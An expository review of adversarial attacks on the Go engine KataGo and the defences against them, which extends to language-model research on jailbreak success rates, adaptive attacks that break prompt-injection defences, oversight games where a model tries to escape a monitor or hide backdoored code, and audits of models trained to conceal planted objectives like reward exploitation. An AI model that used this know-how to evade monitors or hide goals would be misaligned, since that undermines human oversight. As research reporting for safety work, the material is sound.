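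Some direct evidence suggests that more examples help. Wu reported that after two months of training in which a few tenths of a percent of games started from ring positions, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. The adversary's network also suggests that data matters, because it predicts the results of ring fights better than KataGo's network does, even though it is convolutional and far smaller. But it learned from games against an opponent that seldom defends its rings, so it may have learned what KataGo will do rather than which rings are truly safe.

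The network's design and its training could both be at fault. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that can't recognise rings in general but can learn to avoid them in one corner of the board. If an attacker moved to another corner, the network would learn to avoid rings there but forget the first lesson, and training could cycle through the four corners forever. In this scenario, training keeps producing partial solutions because the design makes the general one hard to learn.

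The KataGo project has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, says they misread complicated fights less often but does not mention circular groups. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with Wu, lists circular groups among the things Go engines still struggle with. Tests of the new networks would not isolate the effect of the transformer design, because KataGo now also trains on positions with circular groups.

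## Attempts to defend Go engines, and new attacks on them

KataGo's developers and the researchers who had attacked it both tried to remove the weakness by adversarial training, which means training the engine on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. An engine that has learned to judge many kinds of ring can still lose to an attacker who looks for the kinds it has not learned. The best check on such a defence is an adaptive attack, one trained afresh after the defence is in place, because an old attack shows only whether the engine now resists that attack.

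### Three tests of robustness

Tseng and colleagues proposed three standards for a robust engine, all of them lower than perfect play.

Human robustness requires that an engine not lose games through blunders a person would avoid. In the hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer picks moments in the game at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the engine. The engine fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win. The observer picks the moments because the person would otherwise have to predict the engine's mistakes or outplay it for the whole game. The word "intentionally" rules out wins that come from lucky habits, such as beginners' unnecessary defensive moves.

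Training-compute robustness measures how much computation an attacker needs. Take an engine $\pi$ that uses a fixed amount of computation per move, and consider only adversaries $\alpha$ that use no more than that. If $C(\alpha)$ is the cost of training $\alpha$, the engine's robustness at level $p$ is the cost of the cheapest adversary that holds it to a win rate of $p$ or less:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\alpha}\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

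Experiments can only give an upper bound on the compute needed to train an attacker, because nobody can try every training method. At $p=0.5$, the bound is 100% of the victim's training compute, since a second copy of the engine takes as much compute to train as the first and wins half its games against it. An adversary that wins most of its games after training with 10% of the victim's compute lowers the bound to 10%.

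Inference-compute robustness is an engine's ability to correct its errors by searching more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measure how much search an engine needs to beat a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits per move. If the engine needs more search than this baseline to beat an adversary, searching more is a poor way to correct the errors that the adversary exploits.

These standards ought to be easy to meet in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the engines are far stronger than people. The researchers also already knew which type of attack to defend against, and they could easily teach a novice to stop it.

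### KataGo's own defence

In mid-December 2022, David Wu picked positions from the adversary's games in which a ring attack was under way, added variations by hand, and had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from them. Natural games contain so few large rings that even this small share probably increased the number of games with them by at least 80%.

Over the next six months, the original adversary gradually stopped winning. Against a network from May 2023, it won only 118 of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

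Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended networks, starting at 32 visits and working up to 2,048. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. The win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped the run for a conference deadline.

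The defence had increased the compute needed for the attack. The original run had taken 1,206 GPU-days to reach a 94% win rate at this search level. The retraining took nearly as many to reach half that win rate, although it started from an adversary that could already carry out the ring attack. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

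Retraining also lowered the adversary's win rate against its old victim, the 2022 network, from 97% to 56%. Against a network of a smaller, newer design that KataGo had adopted in 2023, it won 13% of 400 games. The defence may not account for the whole difference, because the networks differ in size and design as well as in training. But an attacker evidently can't count on one adversary to work equally well against every version of an engine.

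### The gift attack

Wu kept adding positions to KataGo's training as players online found other kinds of ring. By December 2023, KataGo's strongest network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the one from May. Tseng and colleagues attacked it in two ways. In one, they started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings, hoping it would find a new attack. After 1,697 GPU-days of further training, it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Its total training came to 6% of KataGo's.

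The attack depends on KataGo needlessly giving away two stones. KataGo has one stone in a gap in the adversary's position and adds a second beside it. The adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone immediately, but that would recreate the board from before it added the second stone, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye for a group that should have died.

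*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It made its first gift at move 206, which did no harm, and then made several more. At move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, after which another gift there would revive a dead group. KataGo made that gift at move 344, and the group was alive three moves later. It made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

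The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule, and the network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions stayed the same whichever version of the superko rule he set. His best guess is that the network has generalised too far, because the choice of superko rule almost never matters and similar shapes come up in ordinary games without causing trouble. He also found that older networks misjudge these positions, although the gift adversary rarely manages to set them up against those networks. The training on rings therefore probably didn't create this weakness.

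Since the mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, search can usually find it. The adversary's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

To save time during training, the researchers stopped games at 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag games out with long ko fights, until 59% of them reached the limit. Scoring these games as losses for the adversary cut the share to 22%. It fell to zero only when the researchers penalized the adversary more for reaching the limit than for any ordinary defeat.

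### More ring attacks

For their other attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues started with the adversary that had beaten the May network. They trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, regularly replacing the victim with KataGo's latest version. The resulting adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The original adversary had built its rings around groups of many shapes, but this one used nearly the same shape every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer kinds of ring that worked reliably.

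They reported both attacks to Wu, who added positions from them to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. That win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after December 2022.

The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network, which took only 293 GPU-days. The new adversary built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when they stopped training.

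| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's win rate | New training, in GPU-days | Adversary's total training as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2022 | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring on the side of the board | 47% at 4,096 | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 1,697 | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096 | 1,098 | 13% |
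| May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096 | 293 | 9% |

The percentages in the last column are based on a newer estimate of KataGo's training compute, so the original attack is listed at 10% of its victim's compute instead of 14%.

The last attack needed new training equal to only 0.7% of the compute used to train its victim, because the attacker, like the defender, could build on earlier work. Tseng and colleagues think the previous run was slow because it used a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve, so the low figure doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to attack. But the results don't suggest that attacks were becoming impractical to train, even though the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training on attack positions as the one from May 2023.

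Search helps the defended networks more than it helped the original, undefended one. The undefended network still lost 72% of its games at 10 million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% with fewer than 100,000 visits.

### Which attacks a person could repeat

Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and tried each attack by hand on the December 2023 network.

The large ring was the easiest. Pelrine won on the third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was sizing the group inside the ring, which had to be big, but not so big that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

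Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make the ring with the fixed inner shape work, although KataGo was using only 512 visits. In the failed games, he built the right shape but KataGo saved its stones in time. In the successful game, he played a move that filled one of the ring's liberties and threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the ring. KataGo gave up the string, which was not yet fatal, but then played elsewhere when it should have saved the ring. It makes the same critical mistake with 4,096 visits. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this kind of double threat, so it may exploit something that Pelrine did not find in the records.

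Pelrine got the gift attack to work only when KataGo played without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to see what follows. An attacker would therefore have to balance the value of moves across the whole board, which a program with access to KataGo's network can do more precisely than a person.

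The defence has made the attacks harder to carry out by hand, but an expert who studies the records can still win. KataGo also clearly fails the test of human robustness, because an amateur could stop any of these attacks almost every time. The defender can beat a ring by capturing the group inside before losing the stones around it, and can beat the gift attack by not giving the stones away.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

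KataGo's developers had to preserve the engine's ordinary strength and could devote only a small part of its training to rings. Tseng and colleagues could put robustness first, and they wanted to know whether repeated defence would eventually leave no new attacks to find.

The researchers started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until the victim's win rate levelled off. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games or had used about as much computation as they had available. The victim played full games against the adversary, so nobody had to select positions by hand.

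During the victim's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The victim learns only from its own moves, so a self-play game, in which it plays both sides, supplies twice as much data on choosing moves. The adversary's games therefore made up

$$\frac{18}{18+2\times 82}\approx 10\%$$

of that data. The researchers had tried other mixtures first. With 20% or more from the adversary's games, the engine often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 5% or less it learned to resist the attack more slowly.

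Every victim soon learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely won every game, even though its opponents played like beginners, and with only 4 visits it often lost. The defence also slightly weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from, though still far stronger than any human.

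Each new adversary found another version of the ring attack. The first kept a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed an area for itself and let the victim cut off a group at its edge. The adversaries of rounds seven and eight built kos into the inner group, and the last one settled on a small diamond shape. A person who could stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but the victims had to learn each version separately.

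The final adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as the final victim, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also beat all the earlier victims at high visit counts. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight had done poorly, which made their victims look robust, but those adversaries had probably got stuck in training. If the researchers had stopped after round eight, they might have wrongly concluded that their defence was strong.

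This adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. The two engines had learned about rings from different examples but had some of the same weaknesses.

### Fresh attacks on the final victim

A real attacker would probably not have copies of the victim from every round. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary directly against the final victim, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim.

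*Iterated adversarial training*, also on the researchers' website, describes how this adversary gets the victim to form bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one empty point, the owner can play on the other. The adversary surrounds a large ring that includes several of these joints and then threatens to cut one. The victim makes the usual connecting move, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have escaped by capturing one of the many adversary stones in atari.

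At 4,096 visits, however, this adversary won only 4% of games, and its progress had stalled. Another new adversary, which started from the finished original one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary did far better against deep search, so the nine rounds seem to have made such attacks harder to find.

But the 4% win rate comes from one training run, and such runs are hard to predict. The original adversary also began to beat deep search only late in its training. The final adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the victim still had weaknesses that a lot of search did not fix. Unlike the bamboo-joint adversary, it also stayed above the yardstick for inference-compute robustness, meaning the victim needed more search to beat it than to beat its own 512-visit copy.

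### The cost of attack and defence

Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, so attack used about 18 times as much compute as defence. The ratio varied from about 4 in the first round to about 150 in the fourth. Some of the adversaries' training was avoidable. The researchers think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round, for example, by choosing easier opponents at the start, but the overall ratio would still have been about 17.

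This ratio makes the defender's position look better than it is, because it compares the resources needed to find an attack with those needed to learn to resist it once it is known. A developer who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them must find every serious one as well as train the engine to resist it, while an attacker needs only one that the developer missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, even though resisting any single known attack takes few resources.

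They also think that training against enough attacks might eventually produce a fully robust engine. Training both sides took an average of about 600 GPU-days per round. At that rate, 100 rounds would take about 1.4 times as much compute as training the May 2024 network, and 1,000 rounds about 14 times as much. Whether either would be enough depends on how many kinds of ring an engine has to learn separately, which nobody knows. The adversaries were still finding new kinds after nine rounds.

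The researchers therefore propose looking for attacks that take less compute and for training methods that learn more from each attack. One candidate is latent adversarial training. The trainer changes the activations inside the engine's network to cause a failure, rather than searching for moves that cause one, and then trains the network to behave well despite the change. This could avoid the compute needed to learn how to lead an engine into a bad position. But the altered activations might not correspond to anything that could happen in a game.

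### Training against many kinds of opponent

All these defences try to correct an engine after it has learned Go by self-play. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest changing the original training so that the engine plays a wider range of opponents, but neither team tested this in Go.

The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II and presented in 2019. AlphaStar trained in a league of programs. The league's main players faced one another, older versions of themselves, and opponents called exploiters. An exploiter trains to find flaws in the main players or in the league as a whole, and it doesn't have to be good at the game in general. The main players then train against it. DeepMind restarted some exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new flaws.

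A Go league of this kind would include adversaries throughout training. It would resemble the nine rounds, but with several attackers at once and from much earlier, before the engine had settled on a faulty way of judging groups. It could be very expensive, because it would need many exploiters, some of which would find nothing.

Policy-space response oracles, a method that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, builds up a collection of policies more systematically. The trainer plays all the policies against one another and works out which mixture of them is hardest to exploit using only policies in the collection. The trainer then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats the process.

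In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the collection starts with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is to always play paper, so that policy joins the collection. The best mixture of the two plays paper every time, so the next policy added always plays scissors. With all three available, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it on average. The method avoids the endless cycling of plain self-play because it keeps the old policies and trains against a mixture of them.

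The guarantee depends on finding a best response at every step, which in Go takes a lot of compute and is unreliable. If training does not produce the ring attack, the collection may appear complete even though every policy in it misjudges rings.

DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, takes another approach. It plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces and whose game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go. DeepNash learns by self-play, but with a modified reward that discourages sudden changes of policy. If a player chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the opponent chooses $b$ with probability $\sigma(b)$, the player's reward $r$ becomes

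$$r-\eta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\eta\ln\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ are reference policies. A player loses reward for choosing an action much more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent does the same. The parameter $\eta$ sets the strength of this effect. In rock-paper-scissors, this stops the players from endlessly switching to counter each other's latest choice. They settle on a stable pair of policies, which becomes the new reference. Repeating this process brings them closer to a Nash equilibrium.

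As with fictitious play, the mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version of the method, which a neural network only approximates. DeepNash also plays without search, which KataGo relies on for much of its strength. DeepNash's good results against people and other Stratego programs are evidence of average-case performance. To learn how exploitable such a program is, someone would have to train adversaries against it, as researchers did with KataGo.

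### Defences that keep learning

The attacks on KataGo all targeted a version whose weights stayed fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine could instead keep training while people use it, or keep a record of past requests to detect someone searching for a weakness. For example, a company that runs a Go engine on its own servers might notice that one account keeps submitting nearly identical ring positions. It could then block the account or train the engine on those positions.

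Learning to resist a known attack takes relatively little compute, which would help here. In the nine rounds, a victim needed about 31 GPU-days on average to learn to beat an adversary that had taken 568 GPU-days to train. A service that detected an attack early could fix the weakness long before the attacker had finished exploiting it.

This works only if the defender can observe the attacker's practice games. KataGo is open-source, so anyone can download it and train an adversary against it in private. An attacker could also train against a public engine and then use the attack on a closed one. In either case, the defender might learn of the weakness only after an attacker has exploited it.

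### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was weaker than the best KataGo network of its time. KataGo's training site records the release of a larger and stronger type of network on 2 May 2024. The researchers chose the older type because supporting the new one would have required extra work on their attack software.

On 22 March 2026, the site added a stronger network that an outside contributor had trained, mostly on KataGo's public data. It added an even larger one on 8 April. KataGo's 25 May software release added experimental support for training transformers, though the playing engine could not yet run them. By early August, transformer networks for play were available, and AI Sensei was already using the strongest.

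The announcements of these networks describe strength and speed but not resistance to attack, and the ratings on KataGo's site come only from games between KataGo networks. The March 2026 network probably inherited some resistance to rings, since KataGo's public data includes self-play games that began from ring positions. But the May 2024 network had also trained on such games and still lost most of its games against an adversary that needed only 293 GPU-days of new training.

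## Weaker examiners tested on chess engines and language models

Researchers have also searched for hidden failures in chess engines and language models. The examiners (the people or programs doing the searching) were not always weaker than the system they examined, and few had close to the million practice games that the Go adversary had. Many also lacked an easy way to confirm a failure, such as the final score in Go.

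### Contradictions in a chess engine's judgements

A person who can't tell whether a chess engine has judged a position correctly may still notice that two of its judgements contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a test on this idea. The examiner picks inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows those answers. If the engine's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

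Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with tree search, as KataGo does. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. They had it search 400 positions for each rating, which is enough for superhuman play.

One check uses forced moves. Sometimes a king under attack has only one square to escape to, and the player has no other legal move. Since there is nothing to decide, the position must be worth the same before and after the move. Suppose the engine rates it at $a=0.6$ before the move and $b=0.1$ after it, both from the same player's side. Whatever the true value $y$ is, the two errors satisfy

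$$|a-y|+|b-y|\ge|a-b|=0.5$$

so at least one rating is wrong by 0.25 or more. The examiner has to know the rules of chess to reach this conclusion, but doesn't have to know who is winning or which rating is at fault.

The other checks follow the same logic. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change either side's prospects if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Swapping the two sides' positions should give each player the other's prospects. Playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change its rating of the position, because the rating already assumes good play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

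The table shows how often Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

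Rotation and reflection probably look worst partly because Fluri and colleagues applied seven transformations to each position and counted the largest difference. They also had to generate these positions artificially, because boards without pawns are rare in master games.

Large contradictions are rare, but a deliberate search finds more of them than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered positions and kept the ones with the biggest contradictions. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per rating, the program found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions across three runs. Random sampling found them in 0.05%.

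More search made Leela more consistent, but only slowly. Eight times as much search cut failures to between a third and about a seventh of their original number. If that trend continued, cutting failures a thousandfold would take between 2,000 and 480,000 times as much search.

Stockfish, a superhuman engine with a different kind of search, also failed all four checks, but its contradictions may be easier to remove. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of this engine. In one, Méndez and colleagues tested it on more than 40,000 positions and found every kind of contradiction they looked for. In the other, Martin and colleagues reproduced these contradictions at the original search depth of 10 half-moves, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. They reported that for each position there is a depth beyond which the contradictions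 disappear. In contrast, KataGo still misjudged rings in all five test positions after a billion visits.

A contradiction is also a smaller failure than a lost game. Fluri and colleagues did not try to beat Leela by steering it into positions it misjudges, so their results don't show that a weak player could. And these checks can't find an error that the engine makes consistently. For example, KataGo might well rate a doomed ring as safe however the board is rotated, and it would then pass a rotation test.

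A more specific check would have caught the error. Wang and colleagues' matched positions, with and without a closed ring, were effectively consistency checks. But they knew which stones to change only because the adversary had already exposed the weakness.

### The same checks on language models

Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events that had not happened yet. For any two events $A$ and $B$, there are two ways to work out the chance that both happen, and they must agree:

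$$P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$$

Suppose a model gives $B$ a 50% chance, and $A$ a 60% chance if $B$ happens. These estimates imply a 30% chance that both happen. If the same model gives $A$ a 40% chance, and $B$ a 30% chance if $A$ happens, the implied chance of both is 12%. The two results should be equal, so the examiner knows that at least one of the model's estimates is wrong before finding out whether $A$ or $B$ happens.

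GPT-4 strongly violated this rule in 58.8% of 51 tests. It did better on a simpler rule, that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, which it strongly violated in 10.9% of 175 tests. When Fluri and colleagues told it to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate on the simpler rule fell to 2.9%, but it did no better on the other rules. Its failure rate on the two-event rule rose to 68.6%, though that is only five more failures and could be chance. Similarly, KataGo learned to handle one kind of ring but still lost to others.

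Newer models also fail simple checks. In late 2025, Hu and colleagues asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate chess positions before and after rotating the board. Each model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. The models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal. These models are not superhuman at chess, so their failures provide little evidence about stronger systems.

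The study does show how a summary figure can hide failures. One average included only the pairs that a model had rated normally. It left out every pair the model had wrongly refused to rate, so it covered as few as 32 of the 500 pairs.

### When the target outgrows the attacker

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of jailbreaks depends on the abilities of the attacking model and the target. They had 22 language models attack 29 others, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get an answer to each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers ran several automated attack methods and recorded the best result for each pair.

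They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to attack. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues converted each exam score $p$ to

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0 for a score of 50% and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. The capability gap $\delta$ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. They then fitted a curve for the success rate $S$:

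$$S=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta+b)}}$$

The number $b$ sets the success rate when the two models are equally able, and $k$ sets how quickly the rate changes as the gap in ability grows. Across the targets used for the forecast, the median curve had $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. The table applies this curve to an attacker that scores 62%, about the same as the strongest attacker in the study.

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
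|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.49 | 51% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The attacker loses most of its power as the target overtakes it, though the curve never quite reaches zero.

Four early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attack far better than their exam scores would predict, possibly because of how Meta trained them to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues left these models out of the median curve, which makes the relationship look more consistent than it was across all 29 targets. Later Llama models mostly followed the general trend, although the Llama 3 family was still somewhat harder to attack than other models of similar ability.

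Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than people. They represent a human attacker by an exam score of 89.8%, which would give a 31% success rate against a target with the same score and about 11% against one that scores 95%. Near the top of the exam, a few questions can change the forecast considerably. Raising a target's score from 96% to 98% widens the gap by 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a rise from 90% to 92%. The forecast also assumes that people attack in much the same way as the automated methods.

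One of their side experiments bears on how skilled an examiner has to be. It varied the language model that grades each attempt during an attack and gives the attacker feedback. Stronger graders were better at picking out the most promising attempt. But when an independent grader checked all 25 attempts afterwards, the success rate was about the same whichever model had given the feedback. An attacker can therefore use a weak grader during the attack if someone else checks all the results.

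### Larger models, longer reasoning and adaptive attacks

Exam scores rise with the size of a model, so size itself may help a model resist attacks. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that one automated attack works less well on larger models within a single family. The evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who include Tseng and Gleave from the Go research. That team also studied models trained to resist attacks and concluded that attackers gain more than defenders as both use more computation.

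Longer reasoning also makes attacks succeed less often, according to work by Zaremba and colleagues that Panfilov and colleagues review. But attackers benefit from extra computation too, whether they use it to prepare each attack or to make more attempts. In Go, more search visits similarly made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe.

These trends describe how models respond to existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in material a model reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

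One of these defences was to train a model on examples of attacks. Only 2% of a fixed set of test attacks succeeded against this model, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Another kind of defence used a separate program to filter out suspicious inputs, but the most resistant of these filters let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

Information about how a defence works made attacks more successful. Against one defence that relies on a hidden test, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about the defence and 95% of the time when given full information.

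Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on each one. This is consistent with the forecast that individual people will become less effective, because a large group can find failures that almost all of its members miss. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one of them would succeed 99.3% of the time.

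Nasr and colleagues allowed their attacks a lot of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results are strong evidence against trusting a fixed set of tests, but they don't establish how much skill or effort a successful attack requires.

### Overseers and the models they oversee

An overseer tries to stop a more capable system from doing harm while the system is working. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with games between two language models. They call the overseer the Guard and the model that tries to get past it Houdini.

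Each model gets two Elo ratings for each game, one for playing as Guard and one for playing as Houdini. As with the Go ratings, the difference between the two players' ratings predicts how often each wins, so a Guard rated 200 points below Houdini should win about 24% of the time. The ratings are separate because a model may be better at catching deception than at deceiving, or the reverse.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between different models' answers. They expected a model to need some minimum ability to play at all, and to stop improving once it played perfectly. Between these points, they assumed that skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. If the slope were 0.5, a model with a general rating 400 points higher would have a game rating 200 points higher.

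How quickly performance rose with general ability differed between games. In Mafia, where five villagers try to identify a hidden killer, more capable models did better in both roles, but the improvement was faster for villagers. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge tries to pick the right one. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained nothing, since each faced an opponent trying to expose its errors. In Wargames, a model called Houdini tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor called the Guard tries to stop it. General ability helped the Guard but hardly affected Houdini.

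Backdoor Code was the only game in which Houdini improved faster than the Guard. Houdini hides a harmful function in a computer program, and the Guard reviews the code. More capable models won more often as Houdini because more of their hidden functions worked. Once a function worked, a more capable model was no better at getting it past the Guard.

From these slopes, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's. At that gap, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven. The overseer can work in stages, checking a slightly stronger model and then using that model to check the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would give a 51% chance overall. The estimates assume the best number of stages for each game.

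| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---:|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The figure for Backdoor Code looks low compared with the results of the games themselves, in which even the strongest models beat the weakest reviewers only about half the time. Engels and colleagues calculated all four figures from fitted lines, because they played only single stages, never a complete chain.

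The calculations also depend on Elo ratings, which can fail badly, as the Go adversary showed. Rating each role separately is better than using one rating for everything, but it still assumes that a Guard that does well against most opponents will do well against all of them. It doesn't account for a weak Houdini that has learned to beat one particular Guard, or a weak Guard that has studied one particular Houdini.

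### Audits for planted faults

To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a fault in a language model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

An automated auditor can repeat such an exercise from scratch, whereas people can't once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes several such auditors that the AI company built from language models in 2025. One of them investigated the model from the human exercise and found its hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

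That improvement is smaller than it may seem. If the copies worked independently and someone could always recognise the right answer, at least one of just four copies would find it 43% of the time. The copies must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, or some correct answers must have been discarded when their findings were combined.

Anthropic found that tools for searching the training data and interpreting the model's internal activations were crucial to success in this exercise. The KataGo attackers had neither kind of tool and relied on being able to run the network as often as they liked.

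Anthropic used another program to hold hundreds of test conversations at once. The program found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to identify the real problems. Anthropic had used the hidden-objective exercise while developing its investigating program, so the 42% may be too high for a new case.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to show one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

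| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of test conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after altering its activations to promote honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

More access did not always help. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The auditor sometimes followed misleading clues or ignored useful tools. In one case, a tool pointed to programming competitions, a close match for the planted behaviour of cheating on programming tests, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Go players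 had a similar difficulty. Wu knew that engines misjudged rings years before anyone worked out how to use one to win.

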